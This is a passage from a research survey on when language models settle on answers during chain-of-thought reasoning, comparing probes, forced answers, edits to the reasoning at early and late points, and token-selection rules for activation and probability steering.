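In the base-16 problem in *Thought Anchors*, the plan to convert the number to decimal made the right answer likely before the model had worked it out. Treating the answer as settled only once the model had worked it out would therefore date it too late.

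Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the words they add push the model to answer when it might have kept reasoning, and that their conclusions concern the answer it would give if forced. They didn't sample many continuations from the boundary, so it shows when an answer becomes available and stable along one solution, but not whether other continuations would have ended the same way.

### Answers available before the reasoning

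Cox and colleagues found much earlier answers, using five small chat models and four yes-or-no tasks. The table extends the anachronism results to all four tasks. Each range covers the five models, and the last two columns show how many originally correct answers changed after an edit to the reasoning:

| Task | AUC of the probe before reasoning | Changed when reasoning was removed | Changed when reasoning was false |
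|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 model-task pairs. The two exceptions were on the sports task, where Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32%. False reasoning usually changed many more answers. Cox and colleagues describe the early answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model has an answer before it reasons but will often give it up when the text supports a different one.

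Reasoning helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, for example, from 65.4% to 89.6%. The probes were also weakest on this task. Both results suggest that the models worked out many of these answers as they wrote. The low rate of change after removal doesn't contradict this, because that test used only questions the model had answered correctly, which are likely to be easier. Scalena and colleagues, by contrast, dropped solutions where the model was right without reasoning. Part of the gap between the early and late estimates of when the answer is settled therefore comes from which examples the researchers kept.

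The two studies agree better on gpt-oss-20b, the one model they share. Cox and colleagues found its answer much harder to read before reasoning began than the small chat models' answers, except on anachronisms. This fits Scalena and colleagues' finding that the boundary comes later in this model.

Forecasting questions fall in between. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the answer a model gave when forced to skip reasoning matched its most common answer with reasoning on 67% of the main test's questions and 56% of a newer set from early 2026. Reasoning changed the usual answer on about a third of the main test's questions but raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, so the changes often didn't make the answer more accurate.

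#### Answers that the text doesn't show yet

A model may also settle on an answer early in its reasoning without stating it. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models on seven benchmarks. At the end of each reasoning step, they converted the model's internal state directly into token probabilities and checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 30%. They then checked whether the text had already given the answer. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, but agreement ranged from 4% to 92% for individual pairs of model and task.

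In 58.0% of the mismatches that Li and colleagues detected, the internal reading barely changed while the text continued. The committed answer never changed during these steps, but that was nearly guaranteed because they selected the steps for their stable readings. As a more independent check, they replaced the text at these steps. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, so the answers didn't seem to depend on that text.

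#### One question asked 210 times

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Over 210 runs with five different prompts, the model recommended walking 194 times, driving 10 times and neither 6 times. Allowing 4,096 tokens for reasoning barely helped. In an earlier round with a limit of 1,024 tokens, reasoning had seemed to reduce the error, but many of those runs ended before the model gave an answer.

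Jo then examined 22 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that recommended walking and in 5 of the 6 that recommended driving. It gave that answer only 17% of the time on unrelated text. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default, which long reasoning occasionally overrides late.

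The oracle is too unreliable to establish this. Even with access to the states for the words of the recommendation itself, it answered "drive" in only 3 of the 6 driving runs. It was right on 2 of the 16 walking runs when Jo asked an open question, and on 11 when Jo asked it to choose between walking and driving. The repeated runs are better evidence. With some prompts, all 20 sampled responses recommended walking, so the outcome was close to settled before the response began. The oracle's readings didn't distinguish the exceptions from the rest.

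### Answers that become stable late

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found almost the reverse of an early boundary. Dalton studied addition in three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from successive stages of training. Two of the versions solved 98% and 99% of 100 problems without any reasoning. Their accuracy fell to between 17% and 22% when they had to answer after reading two thirds of a written solution, and rose to between 89% and 96% after a complete one.

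A wrong answer forced in the middle of a solution doesn't necessarily mean the model had lost the right one. If a solution to 4,827 + 1,395 is cut off after "7 + 5 = 12, write 2 and carry 1", a model that has to answer there may give one of these partial results, even though it would probably finish the sum correctly if it could continue. In such cases, the forced answer is a particularly bad guide to the answer the model would have reached.

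In a further test on four- and six-digit problems, Dalton counted an answer as committed only from the point after which every later forced answer was correct. The date depended on which version wrote the solution and which version read it:

| Share of the reasoning read | Solutions with a stable correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0–18.8% |
| 80% | 0–44.4% |
| 100% | 40.0–84.4% |

This definition makes late dates likely. One wrong answer at any later check cancels all the correct answers before it, so extra checks can only delay the date or leave it unchanged. A solution that ends in a wrong answer never counts as committed, even if that answer was settled from the first line. The results are strong evidence that forced answers are unstable during addition, but they don't show that the outcome was still undecided.

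Dalton also tested whether a complete but wrong solution could override an answer the model already had, using ten problems that both versions answered correctly without reasoning. After reading the wrong solution, the earlier version gave the wrong answer on all ten problems and the later version on seven. Cox and colleagues also found that the text could override an answer available at the start.

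### How the definition changes the date

These studies use the word "commitment" for different events. Suppose a model reasons about whether 437 is prime and ends with the correct answer, "no" (437 is 19 × 23). In this invented example, researchers force an answer after each sentence:

| Sentences read | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "no" | 30% | 55% | 20% | 85% | 40% | 70% | 80% | 92% | 97% |

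The same solution now has four commitment points:

- **Sentence 1**, if commitment means the first correct forced answer. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses this definition and counts all later text as performance, even if the model changes its mind in between.
- **Sentence 3**, if it means the largest rise in confidence, as in Scalena and colleagues.
- **Sentence 5**, if every later forced answer must also be correct, as in Dalton.
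- **Sentence 7**, if the model must also be at least 88% confident.

The dates are unusually far apart because confidence falls at sentence 4. In the solutions that Scalena and colleagues kept, confidence didn't fall back like this after the boundary. Reporting the whole curve can avoid the need to pick a single date. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) does this by sampling five short answers every 30 tokens and recording how many match the final one.

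#### The finite-answer theory

The 88% rule comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*. Their theory covers questions with a fixed set of answers. For a yes-or-no question, they calculate at every token

δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

where each P is the probability that the model would continue at once with a given answer phrase, such as "Verdict: yes". The model commits at the first token where δ favours its eventual answer by at least γ and doesn't switch sides before the answer appears. With γ = 2, "yes" is about 7.4 times as likely as "no", or 88% to 12%. The *lead* is the number of tokens between this point and the written answer.

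Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B fill in short templates with the steps of a calculation and a verdict on the last line. The table shows the average lead in tokens for two values of γ, and for a second set of templates with tighter control of the format:

| Task | Answer appears at token | Lead, γ = 2 | Lead, γ = 8 | Lead, second templates, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum of four numbers even? | 43 | 17.4 | 13.7 | 3.5 |
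| Same task, reworded prompt | 54 | 19.7 | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| Same task, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 4.2 |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 37 | 31.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |

Raising the threshold delayed commitment by up to ten tokens, and changing the template shortened the lead between commitment and the answer by much more. The preference stabilised before the answer appeared in every case, but the length of the lead isn't a fixed property of the model.

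The estimate of when the answer is settled also depends on knowing how the response ends. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that could run during generation and stopped once δ was at least 2 in either direction and had kept the same sign for three tokens. On the even-sum task, it stopped almost immediately and picked the eventual answer only 52% of the time, close to chance. Rules tuned on other examples reached 90% to 100% on the second set of templates.

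Forced and free answers also differ in the even-sum task. The model got all 96 problems right, but its preference between "yes" and "no" switched about four times per response, and its early preference was a poor guide to the answer it would reach by finishing the calculation. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so restarting from any point in a response reproduces the same ending. As they point out, this agreement is automatic and isn't evidence of commitment.

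### Predictable, settled or resistant

The studies disagree less once their results are sorted by the kind of outcome that each one tested:

| Study | Predictable? | Settled? | Resistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | Yes, from the boundary on | Not tested with free continuations | Mostly, to altered numbers after the boundary |
| Cox and colleagues | Yes, before reasoning on three of four tasks | Probably, for many easy questions | Usually to removed reasoning, often not to false reasoning |
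| *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* | For about two thirds of questions | Not tested from successive points | To removed reasoning, in the same two thirds |
| Jo | The oracle didn't separate the two outcomes | Nearly, before the response | To a longer reasoning limit |
| Li and colleagues | Often, before the text gives the answer | Not tested | To replaced text at stable steps |
| Dalton | Forced answers are poor guides midway | Not tested with free continuations | Usually not to a complete wrong solution |
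| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, shortly before the answer | Not tested, because decoding was greedy | To a weak steering push |

The last entry in the table is weak evidence about how settled the model's answer was. The strongest push that Zhang and colleagues tried moved δ by an average of 0.12, while δ was on average 2.58 away from an even split. The push flipped no written answers, but it was probably too weak to do so even if the answers were easy to change.

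Jo's repeated runs are the most direct evidence here of a settled outcome, but they cover only one question. Du and colleagues provide broader evidence. They resampled responses at successive points and found that a small Qwen3 model with reasoning mode on had better than even odds of success throughout most of the responses they analysed. Better than even odds are a much weaker condition than a settled outcome, but they suggest that a correct answer is often the likely outcome well before the model could give it on demand. An experimenter who waits for the commitment boundary may therefore miss the point when the outcome was easiest to change.

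## Correcting or corrupting the text early, midway and late

Experimenters can also edit the text of a response at different points to test when its outcome is easiest to change. They can set a steering vector's strength directly, but an edit's strength depends on its content. Comparing a wrong digit near the end with a complete wrong solution at the start is therefore not a fair comparison of late and early edits.

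### Supplying the first token of an answer

The smallest useful edit is a single token. *On the Tip of the Tongue* asked 16 models factual questions, told them to answer directly, and began each response with the first token of the correct answer. If the answer were "Leonardo da Vinci", the cue might be "Leon". The model then continued by greedy decoding. The main results exclude one-token answers because the cue would be the whole answer.

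On three sets of English questions, the cue corrected between 22% and 49% of a model's errors. It also spoiled some answers that had been right, but every model gained more than three correct answers for each one it lost. The table shows how different openings changed the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

| Start of the response | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
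| First token of the correct answer | +13.0 | +20.8 | +12.7 |
| "Given the question, my answer is:" | +0.8 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Random token | −24.1 | −12.9 | −15.6 |
| Likeliest wrong token | −14.6 | −8.0 | −8.3 |

The first three rows cover all questions, including those with one-token answers, and the last row covers only questions where the model had a plausible wrong start. The uninformative opening made almost no difference, so the benefit comes from the content of the cue rather than from starting the response for the model.

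A cue might help only by narrowing down the guesses. Somebody who knows that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without remembering it. A test for this paired questions with the same type of answer and gave each question both its own first token and its partner's, focusing on pairs where the model had given the two tokens about equal probability. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer to follow the correct token in 74% of cases and the wrong one in 78%. But the four models tested continued more confidently from the correct token in 60% to 67% of questions, where chance would give 50%. They therefore had some knowledge of the answer beyond what the cue provided.

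That knowledge was seldom enough to find the right start without help. When Llama-3.1-8B tried 36 possible first characters, its accuracy improved little, because it was usually still more confident in its original wrong start.

The cue worked best when the correct token was already a likely choice. It fixed about two thirds of the errors where that token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and fewer than a third where the token had ranked below the top thousand. Zur and colleagues similarly found that steering worked better while the desired answer was still a likely continuation.

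A direct-answer prompt, like the one in the experiment by He and colleagues, puts the main choice at the start, so these results don't show that the first token is generally the best place to intervene. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correct first token alone fixed more errors than all the longer correct openings fixed in addition, but every longer opening also contains the first token, so this isn't a comparison between positions. The researchers suggest that the equivalent in a long text would be the first token of each factual claim.

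#### Branching without knowing the answer

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024), a forerunner of this work, changed the first token without using the correct answer. It took the ten most likely first tokens, let the model continue greedily from each, and used the model's confidence in the resulting answers to choose among them. Some of the less likely first tokens led the model to work through the problem, and Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 9.9% to 25.1%. Sampling ten responses in the usual way and taking the most common answer gave only 12.9%, because most samples began by answering directly.

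Wang and Zhou also give examples of branching at later tokens. When the model opened with a wrong answer, "5", branching later seldom corrected the response. But on questions about whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year, branching partway through could work. After "Nicolas Cage was born in", for instance, a model can still write "1964" and work out the answer from the year.

### A wrong first reasoning step

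The first step of a long chain of thought is much longer than a token. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat everything before the first "Alternatively" as one step, and the steps in their benchmark averaged 1,355 tokens.

They first forced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to answer after this step alone. When that answer was wrong, the model's eventual accuracy was 40 percentage points lower than when it was right. This is only a correlation, since whatever made the first step go wrong could also have caused later mistakes. They then changed the first step directly:

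1. They took the summary that a model had written after reasoning its way to a correct answer.
2. They removed the sentences that stated the answer outright.
3. For the incorrect version, they changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10.
4. They placed the text at the start of the model's reasoning, added "Alternatively", and let the model continue.

| Model | Accuracy after the correct version | Accuracy after the altered version |
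|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

The models recovered from the altered step in 28.5% and 37.0% of cases. Liao and colleagues call the change minor because it affects only a few digits, but the altered step gives the model a nearly complete solution with the wrong result, which is very different from an ordinary slip at the start of a solution. The correct version also gives the model a nearly complete solution, and this help explains part of the gap between the columns.

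Their benchmark, LaBoR, uses more natural mistakes and a better baseline. It pairs each of 53 competition problems with a faulty first step written by the 7-billion-parameter model. Liao and colleagues kept only steps from which both that model and a 14-billion-parameter one had failed to reach the right answer. Most of the eight models they tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower when continuing from the faulty step than when starting from the question alone, a difference of about two to six problems. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, did not score lower. These drops are far smaller than those in the first experiment.

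Neither experiment shows that a later error does less harm, because Liao and colleagues never planted one later in the reasoning.

### Disturbing the reasoning at five points

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran the missing comparison on nine reasoning models. They took each model's own correct reasoning, cut it at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, and disturbed the text there in one of seven ways. Some disturbances were misleading, such as a wrong step or an invented theorem. Others were irrelevant, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, or changed the style without intending to change the content. The model then continued eight times, and von Recum and colleagues counted it as having recovered if at least five of the answers were right.

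The models recovered almost completely in most cases, though early disturbances tended to do more damage than late ones. The stronger models also recovered from repeated errors. QwQ-32B still solved 99.1% of logic problems after five wrong steps, with a paragraph of its own reasoning between them. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 63.4% after one wrong step and 45.6% after five.

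The results probably differ from those of Liao and colleagues' first experiment for two main reasons. von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, which makes recovery easier. They also planted a single wrong step rather than a whole solution leading to a wrong answer.

They then tried a one-word correction on the logic problems, adding "Wait" immediately after the disturbance. The table shows the average gain in recovery, in percentage points:

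| Point in the reasoning | After a wrong step | After the start of unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 20.5 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 6.7 |

A correction can help only where the model would otherwise fail, and early disturbances left more failures to fix. The large early gain after unrelated reasoning therefore doesn't establish that "Wait" is more effective near the start. The 20.5-point gain also means that, without "Wait", models failed to recover from at least a fifth of these early disturbances.

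Rewriting the reasoning in different words caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. Normally, about 15% of sentences in the reasoning expressed doubt about what came before. The rewritten text contained fewer such sentences, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in about 8% of the sentences that followed. In several models, rewriting only the first tenth shortened the reasoning by about 60%. A model can therefore pick up a style of reasoning from earlier text, as well as particular claims, and an early edit leaves more of the response for that style to affect.

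#### Is it the position or the problem?

Early errors also did more harm in other tests, but position may not be the main reason. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), an inserted error carried through to the final answer in 33.5% of cases when it came early, 27.4% midway and 22.5% late. Models corrected early errors more often than late ones (29.3% compared with 23.6%), but bypassed late errors much more often than early ones (53.9% compared with 37.2%).

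An early error also has more steps to spread through. Among cases with three or four steps left, the error reached the answer 29.4% of the time when it came early, 23.1% midway and 30.6% late, so the steady decline from early to late disappeared. This doesn't rule out an effect of position, because the late cases in that group came disproportionately from short solutions to harder tasks, where errors spread more easily. The researchers consider difficulty the dominant factor, but they had too little data to control for difficulty, position and remaining steps together.

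A late edit can do the most damage if it states an answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) inserted a conflicting answer into 500 worked solutions to GSM8K problems. The final answer matched the inserted one 5% of the time when the insertion came at the start, 1% in the middle and 39% at the end. Accuracy was likewise highest when the correct answer came last, at 94%, compared with 53% when it was in the middle and 15% when it came first.

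When a model answers from a finished solution, the solution's final lines can affect the answer far more than their share of the text would suggest. Copying may therefore explain some of the damage in tests that corrupt the reasoning and force an answer, including Scalena and colleagues' test with altered numbers.

### One sentence before a forced decision

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a single sentence at many points in a model's reasoning. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text characters. At each turn, it reasoned and then moved left, right, up or down.

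The researchers selected 240 points in this reasoning and stopped the model at each one. They added a sentence naming the model's second choice as the correct move, a neutral sentence, or a sentence supporting its first choice, and then forced a decision. This gave 720 decisions. The next table covers the 201 cases in which the opposing sentence named a move other than the one the model had eventually made in its original response:

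| Probability of the eventual move before the sentence | Decisions that switched to the named move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70–85% | 92.5% |
| 85–95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

One opposing sentence overturned most decisions, even those that looked nearly certain. The neutral sentence changed only 9.6%, so the effect came mainly from the content of the opposing sentence.

The effect declined as the reasoning progressed, with a rank correlation of −0.436 (0 would mean no relationship, and −1 a perfectly consistent decline). It correlated about as strongly with the model's current confidence, at −0.421, but confidence usually rises as the reasoning goes on. After Okcu and colleagues controlled for position, the correlation with confidence weakened to −0.175, so confidence explains only about 3% of the variation in ranks that position doesn't explain.

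In this test, the model had to decide immediately after the sentence at every point, so early sentences didn't have more room to take effect, as they often do in comparisons of early and late interventions. The amount of reasoning before the sentence did vary. A late sentence has to outweigh more text, much of which may already support a different move. This could explain the decline even if no separate process fixes the decision.

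Forcing the decision may also make the sentence look more powerful than it is in ordinary use. The sentence came last and named a move, much like the final answers in *The Last Word Often Wins*, and the model had no chance to check it against the maze. When von Recum and colleagues let their models continue, the models usually recovered from wrong steps. Repeating the maze test and letting the model continue freely would show how many of the switches persist.

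#### Replacing the reasoning so far

Okcu and colleagues also combined the maze from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different move. They cut the borrowed reasoning at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length and again forced a decision. At all three points, the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made in the actual maze only 13% to 17%.

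The first tenth of the borrowed reasoning may have worked almost as well as the first nine tenths because early reasoning in this task mostly describes the maze. A borrowed opening could mislead the model about where it is without containing any decision. The pairs may also be unusual, since the eventual move had an average probability of only 35% in the first tenth of ordinary reasoning, well below the figures for the borrowed reasoning.

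Editing the model's internal state was much less effective than editing the text. Okcu and colleagues added a direction associated with a target move to the last 12 or so reasoning tokens. The model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. They had no direction known to work on this model, so the steering may have failed because they chose a poor direction rather than because late steering is generally weak.

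### Letting a model make a start before helping it

A correction may be more useful once a model has begun working on a problem. *PIVOT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having a stronger teacher model help train a weaker student model on three logic puzzles. The student had 1.7 billion parameters and could solve almost none of the puzzles before training.

The training collected eight attempts at each puzzle, six of which the student wrote alone. In the other two, the student wrote an opening of fixed length, the teacher continued for up to 4,096 tokens, and the student finished the solution. The teacher couldn't delete the student's opening, whereas methods that rewind the text can. The training rewarded correct solutions and also moved the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's throughout the passage the teacher wrote.

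Yang and colleagues varied the length of the student's opening, then tested the trained student on new puzzles. The table gives the average percentage of correct attempts:

| Teacher starts after | Survo | Minesweeper | Kakurasu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 45.90 | 14.81 | 0.57 |
| 512 tokens | 50.70 | 19.25 | 3.52 |
| 1,024 tokens | 49.88 | 17.94 | 3.77 |
| 2,048 tokens | 51.55 | 12.50 | 3.32 |

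Guidance after a short attempt beat guidance from the start on all three types of puzzle. Guidance delayed until 2,048 tokens had been generated did worse than guidance from the start only on Minesweeper, and even there the share of puzzles solved at least once in eight attempts was slightly higher (43.5% compared with 42.5%).

These scores measure what the student learned in training, not the effect of changing one response, because the student wrote every token itself in the test. A useful passage in a training example doesn't necessarily teach the student to write such passages. When Yang and colleagues supplied openings from correct teacher solutions but didn't train the student to imitate them, it solved only 0.14% of Survo puzzles on its own.

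#### Why a short attempt might help

Yang and colleagues consider two explanations. Early tokens often just restate the puzzle, so a teacher that starts later may use more of its 4,096 tokens for useful reasoning. Alternatively, the student may learn more from guidance that builds on its own reasoning, because it will have to continue such text when working alone.

To distinguish between these explanations, they replaced the student's opening with one written by the teacher and kept the rest of the procedure the same. If the benefit came only from moving the guidance to later tokens, this version should have worked at least as well. It did much worse on Minesweeper, which favours the second explanation.

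The result doesn't show exactly why the student's own opening helps. The teacher may be correcting the student's typical mistakes, or the student may learn better after familiar text, even when the text is correct. Comparing correct with incorrect student openings could distinguish these explanations. The swap also tested only one puzzle, and the first explanation could still account for part of the gain.

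Other details of the training can outweigh the advantage of letting the student begin. In a separate Survo experiment, a student trained to imitate the teacher's openings reached 59.05%, higher than any Survo result in the table.

Yang and colleagues point to the limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt to explain the drop on Minesweeper after a long opening. If the teacher uses its full allowance of 4,096 tokens, a student that wrote 512 tokens first has 3,584 left to finish, but one that wrote 2,048 has only 2,048 left. More attempts ran out of space when the teacher started later. Late guidance may therefore have failed because the student didn't have room to complete the revised solution, rather than because its first 2,048 tokens had made the solution impossible to correct. Raising the limit by 2,048 tokens for the late condition would give the student as much room after the teacher's passage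 as it has when the teacher starts immediately.

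## Choosing where to intervene

A developer who can steer only part of a response needs a rule for choosing which tokens to steer. The simplest rules are to steer the first few tokens or a random selection. Other rules are to steer where the next token is uncertain or where the text has drifted from the target. A backtracking method deletes recent text and steers the model as it generates a replacement. A more elaborate rule is worth using only if it works better than steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

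### An opening block or scattered tokens

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compares two random ways of steering part of a response. Stochastic Token Steering steers each token independently with a set probability. Stochastic Block Steering makes one random choice per response and steers either every token in a leading block or none. The paper describes this block as part of the prompt, but it is probably the start of the response, because the reported rates are based on generated tokens and are consistent with steering the first 32 or 64 tokens of a response of up to 128.

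With the same coin, scattered pushes had larger effects, but they also covered more tokens. A 50% coin steered 49% of the tokens when scattered and only 13% with the 32-token block. A fairer comparison matches the share of tokens that the model actually received pushes on. These are results for Gemma-2 2B, with both effects measured by classifiers on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Placement | Tokens steered | Fall in toxicity | Rise in fear |
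|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered, 30% coin | 28.7% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| First 32 tokens, 90% coin | 27.4% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| Scattered, 50% coin | 49.2% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| First 64 tokens, 90% coin | 53.1% | 0.232 | 0.135 |
| Scattered, 90% coin | 86.9% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Doubling the length of the block made almost no difference to toxicity but nearly doubled the rise in fear. The same happened with a 50% coin, where toxicity fell by 0.105 with the shorter block and 0.108 with the longer one, while fear rose by 0.050 and 0.092. A non-toxic opening may be enough to keep the rest of a response non-toxic, whereas a fearful tone seems to need repeated intervention.

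At equal shares of steered tokens, the opening block and the scattered pushes performed about equally well. The block's small lead at around 28% is probably noise. Its effect should grow in proportion to the share of responses it steers, so the results at lower steering probabilities predict a fall in toxicity of about 0.19, but the measured fall was 0.230. At those lower probabilities, the block reduced toxicity much less than scattered pushes did, but this gap isn't evidence about position because many responses received no push.

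Eshraghi and colleagues chose the strength that worked best when they steered every token, then kept it fixed. In a separate test, the best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell, so results at the fixed strength probably understate how well steering only a few tokens can work. Even so, in Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the reduction in toxicity from steering every token.

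### Steering where the model is uncertain

A model's uncertainty about its next token is usually measured by entropy:

H = −Σ P(token) × ln P(token)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. In the "Time flies" example, where the three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the entropy is 0.90. *HTPO* (2026) examined over a million tokens of reasoning and found that those with the highest entropy were typically connecting words such as "however", "therefore" and "because". Tokens with the lowest entropy mostly completed a word or sentence.

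Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, make the case for intervening at uncertain tokens. Their method leaves the model's internal state alone and changes the probabilities of the next token. A separate value model estimates how good the response will turn out to be after each of the likeliest tokens. The method then reweights those tokens:

P′(token) ∝ P(token) × exp(βV)

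V is the estimated value, and β sets the strength of the reweighting, which a gate switches on or off at each step. Hu and colleagues compared gates that chose random tokens, the first tokens, tokens with high entropy, and tokens after which the model's attention reached further back. They tested the gates on two small base models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions.

The entropy gate gave the best results at nearly every budget. Steering only the first tokens was competitive on harmful requests when the budget was small, but steering a longer opening block added little, and on ordinary instructions it made the responses worse. This fits the evidence that safety training mostly changes the opening of a response. In the main experiments, which covered more models, steering between 20% and 80% of the tokens usually worked best, with an entropy threshold of around 1.0.

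Part of the entropy gate's success follows from the reweighting formula. Suppose the value model scores one token 1 point above the alternatives, and β is 1. If that token has a probability of 50%, reweighting raises it to 73%. If it has a probability of 1% because another token is almost certain, reweighting raises it only to 2.7%. Skipping nearly certain tokens therefore loses very little, whether or not the uncertain ones matter to the meaning. Activation steering doesn't have this limit, because a strong enough push can overturn a nearly certain choice, and it can also change the KV cache.

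Entropy is an imperfect guide to which tokens decide an outcome. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some uncertain tokens are unimportant and that some nearly certain ones have large effects later. In GPT-3.5, a token's probability was almost unrelated to whether the outcome distribution changed at that token.

#### Uncertain tokens in mathematical reasoning

The evidence for entropy is stronger in mathematics. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared base models with versions trained further by rewarding correct answers. Given the same text, the two versions had different most likely next tokens at only 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the trained version's top token was nearly always among the base model's five most likely, and the base model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere.

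The researchers then let the base model write solutions to MATH-500 problems, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. With greedy decoding, this match is almost guaranteed, because the procedure writes out the trained model's own solution token by token. The experiment shows how few tokens separate the two models' solutions, but the matching accuracy adds no evidence beyond that.

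A more informative test substituted the trained model's choice only where the base model's entropy was above 1.2. This rule can be applied without knowing where the models disagree. It affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. The resulting accuracy matched the trained model's for one of the four pairs of models, came close for another, and was clearly better than the base model's for the other two.

When Akgül and colleagues intervened at the right positions but inserted a random alternative from the base model's 20 most likely tokens, accuracy was no better than without intervention. So a developer who uses entropy to choose the position still needs a trained model, a value model or another way to choose a good token.

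### Steering where the text has drifted

*Right Token, Right Time* proposes choosing which tokens to intervene at based on how far the model's state is from the target behaviour. The method builds a direction from sparse-autoencoder features that are more active in text showing that behaviour, such as fear, than in neutral text. It uses this direction both to steer the model and to measure how closely the model's current state aligns with the target.

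The simpler rule, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), steers the least-aligned tokens:

s = h · u, with a push if s ≤ τ

Here h is the model's state before the push, and u is the direction, signed so that a higher s always means closer to the target. The researchers set the threshold τ to match the intended budget, so with a budget of 20%, the rule steers roughly the 20% of tokens furthest from the target.

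CFP looks at one token at a time, so it treats a brief dip in an otherwise fearful passage like the start of a long neutral one. Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) adds a memory of recent tokens. At each step t it calculates:

- the standardised alignment, ŝₜ = (sₜ − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of s on separate calibration text;
- the shortfall, eₜ = s* − ŝₜ, where s* is the desired alignment;
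- a running average of the shortfall, ēₜ = (1 − β)ēₜ₋₁ + βeₜ, which starts at zero;
- the probability of a push, pₜ = p₀ + κₚeₜ + κᵢēₜ, cut off at 0 and 1.

The rule then pushes with probability pₜ. The constant p₀ sets the budget, κₚ determines how strongly the rule reacts to the current token, and κᵢ determines how strongly it reacts to recent tokens.

#### Three steps of CLABS

The experiments used s* = 0.75, β = 0.2, κₚ = 1 and κᵢ = 0.2. As an invented example, suppose the budget requires p₀ = −0.5 and the first three alignments are 0.05, −0.25 and 0.05.

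| Step | Alignment | Shortfall | Running average | Probability of a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 23% |
| 2 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 28% |

At step 2, for example, the running average is 0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.312, and the probability of a push is −0.5 + 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.312 = 0.56. Steps 1 and 3 have the same alignment, but a push is more likely at step 3 because the text has been off target for longer. If the shortfall stayed at 0.70, the probability would rise toward 0.34.

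Because the running average starts at zero, CLABS is slightly less likely to steer the first few tokens than later tokens with the same persistent shortfall. This difference mostly fades within about ten tokens as the average builds up.

#### Results at equal budgets

The experiments compared CFP and CLABS with four other rules on two models and three targets (toxicity, fear and sadness). The first rule chose tokens at random, the second used entropy, and the third used a rise in entropy. The fourth chose tokens whose states the sparse autoencoder reproduced accurately. In the test, the share of tokens each rule steered stayed within 4 percentage points of the intended budget.

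The CFP and CLABS rules changed behaviour most in all six combinations of model and target. When the fewest tokens were steered, their effect was two to three times that of the random and entropy-based rules. With about half the tokens steered, CLABS produced 89% to 92% of full steering's effect on emotion. The differences between rules shrank as more tokens were steered, because the rules selected many of the same tokens.

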